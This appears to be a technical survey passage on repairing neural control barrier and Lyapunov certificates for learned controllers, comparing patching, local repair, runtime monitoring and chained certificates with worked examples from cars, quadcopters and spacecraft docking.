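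### Patching the boundary on a grid

An earlier approach recomputes B from the equations of motion. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* assigns to each state the smallest safety margin the system will ever have if it starts there and always uses the best available input. For the car, the obvious margin is the gap d. With full braking, the smallest gap over the next t time units is d − vt + t²/2, until the car stops at t = v. The smallest gap is then d − v²/2, which is the barrier function from before.

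At d = 5 and v = 4, the gap suggests that the car is safe. Looking one time unit ahead lowers the value to 1.5, and looking two ahead lowers it to −1, so the state moves to the unsafe side. A program does this on a grid of states by repeating

h_new = h + Δ min(0, h'),

where h is the current function, Δ is a small time step, and h' is the highest rate of change that any input can achieve. The value falls only where no input can stop it from falling.

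In *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Tonkens and Herbert (2022) start the reachability calculation from an existing candidate barrier function and update the whole grid, which limits the method to about six state variables.

Most of those updates are unnecessary if the candidate is wrong in only a few places. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Tonkens, Toofanian et al., 2023) updates only the grid points near the boundary, where |h| is below a threshold. After each round, the algorithm keeps the points whose value changed, adds their neighbours, and drops any that are no longer near the boundary. It stops when no points are left. The set where h ≥ 0 is then provably the largest part of the original set in which some controller can keep the system forever.

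The proof covers only the grid points, not the states between them. It also assumes that the original set contains no unsafe states, so the method repairs failures of the third condition but not the second.

In a test on adaptive cruise control, Tonkens and colleagues used the distance to the obstacle as the candidate barrier function, with nominal controllers that would have crashed without a filter. With the unpatched function, 14 of 100 runs failed. After patching, none failed, and patching took 2% as many updates as the global method.

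The tests on simulated quadcopters began with learned barrier functions. This table gives the share of runs that became unsafe when each function served as a safety filter.

| State variables | Controller being filtered | Learned function | Refined everywhere | Patched near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | neural | 66.1% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| 4 | linear quadratic regulator | 52.7% | 2.4% | 4.2% |
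| 6 | neural | 2.3% | 6.1% | 0.5% |
| 6 | linear quadratic regulator | 57.3% | 16.2% | 0.7% |

Patching cut the computation by a factor of 13 or 14 with four state variables and about 100 with six. With six variables, refining the whole grid made the neural controller less safe than no refinement. Tonkens and colleagues suspect that the grid was too coarse, which would also explain why some runs still failed after patching.

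### A new obstacle after deployment

A valid barrier function can become invalid when the surroundings change. If a rock falls into a mine tunnel, the unsafe set grows, and B may be positive where the rock lies. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the old controller and B everywhere except in a box around the new obstacle.

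They work in discrete time, where the third condition becomes B(next state) ≥ λB(x) for some λ between 0 and 1. By default, the box extends beyond each side of the obstacle by twice the obstacle's width, so an obstacle from 2 to 3 along some axis gives a box from 0 to 5.

Inside the box, the method needs a new function B_new that is at or above 0 wherever trajectories enter, is negative on the obstacle, and meets the third condition with its own constant λ'. Training a new network would be slow, so Lv and colleagues reuse an old one. A network's output is a weighted sum of the values φ(x) that its second-to-last layer computes. They keep φ, stretch and shift the new box to fit the region on which the old network was trained, and look only for new weights w in the last layer:

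B_new(x) = w · φ(T(x)),

where T is the stretch and shift. For a fixed controller, every condition at a given state is now a linear inequality in w. Suppose φ is (2, 1) at some state and (1, 3) at the next one, with λ' = 0.5. The third condition requires w1 + 3w2 ≥ 0.5(2w1 + w2), which simplifies to w2 ≥ 0.

Lv and colleagues impose these inequalities on a grid of states, with a margin based on Lipschitz constants so that they also hold between the grid points. A linear program then minimises the total violation, and the repair inside the box succeeds if that total is zero.

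If it isn't, the method tries two more expensive stages:

1. It adjusts the controller inside the box by gradient descent to reduce the remaining violation, and solves the linear program again after each change.
2. If time runs out, it trains a new controller and a new B_new from scratch, but only for the box.

The two functions also have to fit together at the edge of the box. Lv and colleagues multiply B_new by a positive constant α and require

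α × (lowest B_new just after entering) ≥ λ × (highest B just before entering),

(lowest B just after leaving) ≥ λ'α × (highest B_new just before leaving).

These conditions extend the third condition to steps that cross the edge, so the combined function never becomes negative along a trajectory. A reachability program finds the states where trajectories cross the edge.

The two inequalities are stricter than safety requires. It is enough that B_new ≥ 0 on entry and B ≥ 0 on exit. Suppose λ and λ' are both 0.9, B is at most 5 before entry and at least 3 after exit, and B_new is at least 1 on entry and at most 2 before exit. The first inequality then requires α ≥ 4.5 and the second requires α ≤ 1.67. No α satisfies both, so the check fails even though every value is positive and the system is safe.

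Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four small test systems. Their method succeeded in all 20 cases. Retraining the controller and B for the whole state space succeeded in three, each with a system's first obstacle, and hit the two-hour limit in the other 17. The times below are in seconds and include the final check.

| System | Global retraining, first obstacle | Local repair, first obstacle | What the first repair needed | Local repair, later obstacles |
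|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 | 68 | adjusted controller | 14 to 15 |
| B2 | 1,310 | 50 | adjusted controller | 11 to 54 |
| Mountain car | 1,114 | 322 | local retraining | 28 to 29 |
| Pendulum | over 7,200 | 932 | local retraining | 83 to 86 |

The reported speed-up of 17.3 times is the average over the three cases where global retraining worked, with ratios ranging from 3.5 to 26. Global retraining also started from scratch, and the paper doesn't include the fairer baseline of continuing to train the existing networks.

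For 15 of the 20 obstacles, the linear program alone was enough. On the mountain car and the pendulum, this depended on reusing a function that the method had already repaired or retrained for an earlier obstacle, so the slow first repair sped up the later ones. When the method started from the original B every time, the first two stages failed for all five obstacles.

The size of the box also affects whether the repair succeeds and how long it takes. At 0.6 times the default margin, the repair failed on all four systems. On the pendulum, the linear program took 14.5 seconds at the default size. At 1.2 times the default margin, the controller had to change and the repair took 160 seconds. At 1.4 times, only local retraining worked, and it took 863 seconds.

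After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% below that of the original controller. Some loss is expected because the system now has to avoid places it used to pass through.

The alternative to repair is *shielding*, in which a program checks every action while the system runs and overrides the unsafe ones. With one obstacle on B2, shielding took 102 seconds of computation over 200 runs, while a single repair took 50 seconds. Repair therefore takes less computation than shielding only after about 100 runs, and would be a poor choice for an obstacle that soon disappears. Lv and colleagues also assume that the system knows exactly where the obstacle is, and that no single step leads from one repaired box directly into another.

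### Checking only the states ahead

A running system visits a tiny part of its state space, so a verifier could check B only where the system might go next. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) do this while the system runs, in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*. At each step, their monitor uses the equations of motion and the limits on the input, but not the controller, to compute a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time.

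If this region contains no unsafe state, the monitor does nothing more. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and an unsafe state for a point where B = 0. B is a ReLU network, so the monitor can quickly check the conditions on the linear piece around that point. It then checks the neighbouring pieces of the boundary that lie in the region. If any piece fails, the monitor triggers a backup controller.

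The test case was one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a new control input every 0.1 seconds. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead. An ordinary verifier had run for two hours on one network, with eight layers of 16 neurons, without reaching an answer. The monitor found violations in that network during operation.

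For a network that the ordinary verifier had already shown to be invalid, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A warning doesn't repair B, but Henzinger and colleagues suggest adding the violations to the training data. The backup controller may act too late if the system is already close to leaving the certified set.

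### Tracing a failure back to an earlier action

The action that makes a crash unavoidable can come well before the crash. Suppose the car chooses an input once per time unit and coasts at v = 4 from d = 9. It passes d = 5 and d = 1 and then hits the truck. Stopping takes a distance of 8, so braking at d = 5 is already too late, and the action at d = 9 has to change.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) automates this search with a method called ReachECO, which needs no barrier function. It works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and use one fixed action in each. A verifier computes boxes that contain every state the system can reach at each step. If some box leads to an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for another action there. If none works, it goes back one step and looks for an action that can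 keep the system safe for one step longer.

In the car example, the program first looks for one safe step from d = 1, then two from d = 5, then three from d = 9. Full braking from d = 9 gives gaps of 5.5, 3 and 1.5, so the search succeeds. The verifier then restarts from the earliest step the change affects. Fixes for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one controller that fixes all the failures.

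Any repaired controller the program returns is proved safe for a set number of steps. If the verifier also finds that the boxes for the next step lie inside those for the current one, trajectories can never leave them, so the proof covers all future time. The program can also stop without an answer.

On adaptive cruise control, the program repaired all five learned controllers and proved them safe for all time. This took about 19 seconds when Kresse and colleagues gave the program only the definition of a collision, and about 2 seconds when they also gave it the states from which a crash is unavoidable. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

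In another task, a controller for a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier could not rule out a violation after three steps. ReachECO changed the action in 39 cells within 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed verification. The original controller may already have been safe, because the boxes also contain states that the car cannot reach. All of the test systems have few state variables, and the search needs a lot of computation when the decisive action comes many steps before the failure.

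## How the two repairs differ

A counterexample to a Lyapunov function V or a barrier function B is a single state where an inequality fails. Repairing V is often harder, but the arguments for this vary in strength, and one relies on an experiment that compares unlike things.

### Ordering states and separating them

A barrier function only has to separate the states inside a set from those outside, while a Lyapunov function V has to decrease along every trajectory, from its highest value at the start to zero at the target. Raising V at one state therefore makes it harder for V to fall from the state before it, and lowering V makes it harder for V to fall to the state after it.

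Take the cart and its failed candidate V = x1² + x2², and read the state every 0.25 time units on a run that passes through (1, −0.5). The values of V are

2.11, 1.31, 1.15, 1.25, 1.33, 1.26, 1.04,

where 1.25 is the value at (1, −0.5). To make V fall at the next step, we could raise 1.25 to 1.40. But then the step before it goes from 1.15 to 1.40. Raising 1.15 to 1.50 moves the problem back again, to the step that starts at 1.31. Only when we raise that value too, to 1.60, does V fall at every step. Lowering values pushes the problem forward instead: if we cut 1.33 to 1.20, V rises at the next step, to 1.26.

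Most changes of this kind do not harm a barrier function. In discrete time, the third condition is B(next state) ≥ λB(x), and the designer may choose λ = 0. B can then take any nonnegative values on the certified set.

When λ is above 0, the barrier condition also limits B at each state based on its value at the next, but the limit loosens as we go back. If we lower B at some state to 0.1 and λ is 0.5, B can be at most 0.2 one step earlier, 0.4 two steps earlier and 0.8 three steps earlier, so the limit soon stops mattering. For a Lyapunov function with decay rate κ, raising V to v requires V to be at least v/(1 − κ) one step earlier and v/(1 − κ)² two steps earlier. This requirement grows as we go back, and it stops mattering only where V was already high enough.

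Barrier repair is more local than Lyapunov repair only when B already has the right sign, so that the certified set itself is correct. Suppose the car from the previous section coasts at v = 4 through d = 9, 5 and 1 and then hits the truck. Unless the controller changes, B has to be negative at all three states, so the correction also spreads to earlier states. Adding a state to the certified set likewise requires adding every state that follows it.

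### Slack away from the boundary

The cart can also serve as a barrier problem. Let every state further than r from the origin be unsafe, and try B = r² − x1² − x2². At the state (s, −0.5s), B is r² − 1.25s² and B' is −0.5s², so

B' + B = r² − 1.75s².

The condition holds in this direction up to s = 0.76r and fails from there to the edge of the disc, at s = 0.89r. It holds at all states within 0.84r of the origin. By contrast, V = x1² + x2² rises at (s, −0.5s) for every s > 0, and its counterexamples fill two wedges that reach the target.

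As with V, claiming less does not help. A smaller r gives a smaller disc with the same proportion of failures near its edge.

The slack comes from how engineers chose to write the barrier condition. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) recount in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that a later, less conservative condition replaced the original and gave the function more freedom far from the boundary. If we required that B never fall, that condition would fail at exactly the states in the disc where V rises. We could loosen the condition further, to B' + 10B ≥ 0, and it would then hold up to s = 0.88r. But no multiple of B helps at the edge, where B is zero and still falling.

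The cart does leave the disc there, so a repair is still needed even though slack reduces the number of counterexamples. Both certificates need a new shape, and the same shape works for both. With the repaired V = 1.75x1² + 0.5x1x2 + 0.75x2², the function B = 0.69r² − V is negative everywhere outside the disc and certifies every starting state within 0.61r of the origin.

Lyapunov functions can have slack too. The theorem of Liu and colleagues allows V to rise in small patches, and their proof limits its climb above its starting value along the way to an amount proportional to the patch size ε. This slack depends on the size of each patch, whereas a barrier function's slack depends on distance from the boundary. B can therefore fall over large areas of the interior without a violation. Each of the cart's wedges fills an eighth of any ring around the origin, far more than the theorem allowed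 in Liu and colleagues' worked example, so the theorem is very unlikely to help here.

### Oscillation without damping

Without brakes and with the controller u = −x1, the cart's closed loop is x1' = x2 and x2' = −x1, and the state circles the origin at a constant distance forever. The function B = r² − x1² − x2² is a valid barrier function for the disc of radius r, because B' = 0, so B' + B = B, which is at least 0 inside the disc.

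No Lyapunov function can prove convergence for this loop. The state returns to its starting point every 2π time units, so V returns to its starting value and cannot have decreased throughout. The repair must therefore change the controller, since retraining V cannot help. With u = −x1 − x2, for example, V = 1.5x1² + x1x2 + x2² decreases at the rate x1² + x2².

If the property is false, the controller or the claim has to change, whether the certificate is a Lyapunov function or a barrier function. The loop in the example is safe but does not converge. The cart with a wall at x1 = −0.2 has the opposite problem. Its original controller has a valid Lyapunov function, but no barrier function can certify the run from x1 = 1, because that run hits the wall. The first example therefore does not show that Lyapunov repair needs a new controller more often than barrier repair does.

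If the system is stable or safe, the comparison favours Lyapunov functions, because every asymptotically stable equilibrium has one, while some safe systems have no barrier function. A small modelling error can make even the oscillator unsafe. If the second equation becomes x2' = −x1 + 0.01x2, then B' = −0.02x2² and the state slowly spirals out of the disc.

### What failed runs provide

A finite run can show a collision but not a failure to converge. For barrier repair, engineers can therefore collect states where the system itself failed, measure how often it stays safe, and try to predict failures before they happen. In the runs that Yu and colleagues plot, the estimated time until the barrier function B turns negative reaches zero before the estimated time until a collision does. They don't offer a monitor that predicts failures for Lyapunov functions.

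Setting a deadline solves much of this problem. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained neural controllers to dock a simulated spacecraft without exceeding a speed limit that depends on distance. They ran each controller 4,000 times, with at most 2,000 steps per run. The smallest network, with two layers of four neurons each, docked in only 10% of its runs. The step limit makes it possible to measure docking as a success rate, although some of the failed runs might have docked later.

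Their results also show that failures can be easy to observe but hard to prevent. Safety was harder than docking for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons per layer, which docked every time but obeyed the speed limit in only 30% and 5% of runs, respectively.

Adding violations of the barrier conditions to the training data made the drone safer than training on observed collisions alone. Violations of the Lyapunov conditions are likewise available for Lyapunov repair.

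The Lyapunov repair lacks a measure of success that doesn't depend on V. When Yu and colleagues retrained V and the controller together, the decrease condition held more often afterwards, but we can't tell how much of this came from the controller flying better and how much from V fitting the same flying better. The barrier repair can be judged by how long the drone spends in the unsafe set. Reporting how many runs reach the target by a deadline would provide a similar measure for the Lyapunov repair.

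### Patching one part of the state space

The local repair by Lv and colleagues replaces B only inside a box around a new obstacle. When a trajectory enters or leaves the box, safety requires only that the function on the other side is at or above 0. A patch to V must meet a stricter condition, because V must keep falling whenever a trajectory enters or leaves the patched region.

This limits where a patch can work. If a run enters the box from a state where V = a and leaves to a state where V = b, the new function must take decreasing values between a and b inside the box, which is possible only if b is less than a. In the cart's sequence above, suppose the box contains only the state with V = 1.25. The run enters from 1.15 and leaves to 1.33, so no patch can work. A box that contains the four states with V = 1.15, 1.25, 1.33 and 1.26 is large enough. The run then enters from 1.31 and leaves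 to 1.04, and the new function could take the values 1.25, 1.20, 1.15 and 1.10. The patch must extend far enough beyond the states where V rises that every trajectory passing through it leaves to a lower V than it entered from.

Lv and colleagues multiply their new function by a constant to fit it to the old one, then compare the extreme values over all the crossings. This would usually fail for V. Suppose one run enters the box from a point where V = 9 and leaves to a point where V = 8, and another enters from V = 3 and leaves to V = 2. The test would require the new function to be below 3 after every entry and above 8 before every exit, but the function has to decrease between entry and exit. The values have to match for each run separately, for instance by making the new function equal to V along the whole edge of the box.

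No published method seems to patch a Lyapunov function in this way. Lv and colleagues call their combined function V, but it is a barrier function. In the work on switched systems discussed earlier, Huang and colleagues require a drop in value at every switch, but they train all their functions together and don't repair an existing one.

The closest alternative is a chain of certificates. To dock a spacecraft, Mandal and colleagues first train a controller and a certificate V0 for a small region around the goal. They then train a second pair to reach the set where V0 is at or below a level β0. The first controller then takes over, and V0 falls at each step until the spacecraft docks. Control never passes back, so there is no need to compare the values of the two certificates. Within 12 hours, a single certificate could cover starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis.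 A chain of five covered positions up to 11 metres away and took a little over 5.7 hours to train and verify.

A chain of functions could probably also repair a V that rises only between two levels. V would certify the approach to the upper level, a new function would certify the passage from there to the lower level, and V would certify the rest of the way. The new function would have to cover the whole ring between the levels instead of a small box, so this repair would be less local than that of Lv and colleagues. It would not work for the cart, whose V = x1² + x2² rises at every level.

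### The number of runs

For their drone, Yu and colleagues monitored 25,000 runs to repair the Lyapunov function and 1,000 to repair the barrier function. They conclude that Lyapunov repair requires much more training data, which may be true, but these experiments can't show it.

The barrier function and the drone task both came from SABLAS, an existing method for learning controllers with barrier functions. SABLAS had no Lyapunov function, so Yu and colleagues extended its code and trained their own. If they chose the network or loss poorly, that could account for part of the extra data.

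The two repairs also started from different violation rates, and those rates measure different inequalities. Before repair, the Lyapunov function met its decrease condition most of the time, while the barrier function violated its third condition more than half the time. Halving a small number of violations may be harder or easier than removing most of a large number.

Yu and colleagues also don't report how the result changes with the number of runs. The Lyapunov repair might have done as well with 5,000 runs, or even 1,000. Their ship experiment, however, suggests that repairing a barrier function can take many runs, since they monitored 35,000 over two rounds.

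How much data each repair needs remains an open question. A fair test would train V and B for the same controller with the same method until both violate their conditions equally often. It would then repair each with 1,000, 5,000 and 25,000 runs and evaluate both on the same new runs, with a deadline for reaching the target.

### What the two repairs share

A valid Lyapunov function also supplies a barrier function, B = c − V, for any sublevel set it certifies, as in the cart-and-wall example. A successful Lyapunov repair therefore also proves that the system, if started inside the set, avoids any unsafe states outside it. A barrier function need not guarantee convergence, as the oscillator example shows.

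The same software can check both Lyapunov and barrier conditions. In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues write that switching from a Lyapunov condition to another property usually means changing only a few lines of code. Counterexample-guided synthesis also works for both, and at many counterexamples the learner can either satisfy the failed condition or exclude the state. If V rises at a state inside the claimed region, the learner can make V fall there or raise its value above the claimed level. If the third barrier condition fails at a state, the learner can raise B' + B or make B negative there. In either case, the second option leaves the state outside the certified region, so it isn't available for a state that the certificate must cover.

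Because of this choice, a counterexample no longer gives a single linear constraint on the coefficients, even when V or B is quadratic. The constraints become linear again if the designer fixes in advance the region where the condition must hold.

Both repairs also require new verification. A local barrier patch takes less work to verify, because the old proof still covers steps that stay outside the box, but retraining a whole network means repeating the full verification.

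### Tasks that need both certificates

A delivery drone has to reach its destination and avoid other drones, so its controller needs both certificates, and changing the controller to repair one can break the other. The undamped oscillator stays in its disc but doesn't converge. If we replace its controller with the cart's original one, u = −2x1 − x2, it converges but can leave the disc. A run that starts on the edge at (0.89r, −0.45r) swings out to about 1.03r. If we only add damping, with u = −x1 − x2, the loop converges and B' = 2x2², so the old barrier function remains valid. A repair program that checked only for convergence could return either controller.

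Safety repairs can also break convergence. A common design computes the input at each moment from both certificates, enforcing the barrier condition strictly and relaxing the Lyapunov condition when the two conflict. Reis and colleagues show that this can create new equilibria at the edge of an obstacle, some of them asymptotically stable.

In their example, a point in the plane moves with whatever velocity the controller chooses, and

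V = 3x1² + ½x2².

The target is the origin, and the obstacle is a disc of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). At the top of the obstacle, (0, 4.5), V falls fastest straight down, but the barrier condition forbids moving down. Going round the edge would first raise V from 10.1 to 12.15. So the point stays at the top, and so do all trajectories that arrive nearby. Even a run from (4, 4), well to the side, fails to reach the target. (Their printed test for such a trap fails at this point because it compares the curvature of V and B in every direction, whereas only the direction along the edge matters.)

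The remedy here is to change V, even though it is a valid control Lyapunov function. With the round function V = ½x1² + ½x2², moving along the edge in either direction immediately lowers V, so nearby states no longer get stuck at the top. A state that starts exactly above the obstacle still does. Reis and colleagues also rotate V around the origin as the state nears the obstacle, so that the slopes of V and B never line up at the obstacle's edge. They prove that this leaves no equilibria on the edge, and all their simulated trajectories reached the target, but they do not prove convergence in general.

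Reis and Aguiar (2024), in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, call a pair of certificates *compatible* if the controller built from them has no stable equilibrium except the minimum of V. They derive sufficient conditions for compatibility for quadratic certificates and two simple classes of systems, one of them linear. Two certificates that are valid separately may therefore still need to be checked together.

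Another approach uses one function for both properties. In *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021) introduced a learned version that also allows for uncertain quantities such as a drone's mass. Their function V is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. It is at most c on safe states and above c on unsafe ones. At every state except the goal, some input must achieve V' ≤ −λV, where λ > 0 is a decay rate. When the uncertain quantities enter the dynamics linearly, checking their extreme values is enough, provided the same input works for all of them.

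With a single function there is only one condition on the input, so two conditions can't demand opposite inputs. The conflict moves into training, where V has to have a shape that suits both tasks. Sometimes no such shape exists. Suppose the unsafe set is a bounded region with safe states all around it. V is above c inside and at most c around it, so it has a peak somewhere inside. A smooth V has zero slope there, so V' = 0 for every input, and the condition fails. (An obstacle for a robot usually blocks a position at every speed, so it is not bounded in the full state space and this argument doesn't apply directly.)

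In simulation, the method kept a Segway that had to duck under an obstacle safe in every run, compared with 21% of runs for the better of two versions of a controller that plans several steps ahead. The planner was at a disadvantage because it used a linear approximation. Dawson and colleagues trained on sampled states and found scattered states where V did not fall fast enough. They argue that the theorem of Liu and colleagues covers these states because they are sparse, but sparseness is not enough, because the theorem also limits the size of each patch of such states.

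Mandal and colleagues do obtain proofs for their spacecraft. They work in discrete time, and their certificate has three conditions:

- V is at most β at every starting state,
- V is at least α at every unsafe state, where α > β,
- V falls by at least ε at each step from any state outside the goal where V is at most β.

If a run starts where V is at most β, V never reaches α, so the run avoids the unsafe states. V has a lower bound and can't keep falling by ε forever, so the run must reach the goal. V only has to fall where it is at most β, so a peak inside an obstacle doesn't violate the conditions. The conditions don't apply inside the goal, so they don't prove that the spacecraft stays there. Reaching the goal safely is enough for docking, but it is a weaker guarantee than asymptotic stability.

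The training loop retrains V and the controller together and rechecks the conditions after each round, so a change that improves docking but breaks the speed limit produces a new counterexample. It also fixes V at 1.2 on unsafe states and −10 on the goal, and trains the network only for the remaining states. The condition on unsafe states then holds automatically, although the verifier still has to show that no step from the certified set leads into an unsafe state. Only one run produced a verified certificate without these fixed values, for the smallest starting region, while all five runs that used them succeeded on the next larger region, in two hours on average.

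Mandal and colleagues set ε, the minimum certified decrease in V per step, to only 10⁻⁷. The proof alone therefore guarantees only that V falls from 1 to 0 within ten million steps, whereas most controllers averaged about 50 to 60 steps to dock in simulation. A small ε also leaves little room for model error. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance and a disturbance moves the next state by at most δ, V still falls by at least ε − Lδ. With L = 1, the proof guarantees a decrease only if disturbances move the state by less than 10⁻⁷.

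Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, train for this margin directly. They require V to fall by ε at every state within δ of the predicted next state. One version of their training searches this neighbourhood for the highest V, another adds Lδ to the required fall, and a third penalises a large L. On a pendulum and the docking task, the certified δ grew by up to 4.6 times over the baseline, and the success rate under strong disturbances by up to 2.4 times. The tolerance depends on the ratio of ε to L. Halving V everywhere would halve both and leave the tolerance unchanged, so training has to make V flatter without reducing how much it falls at each step.
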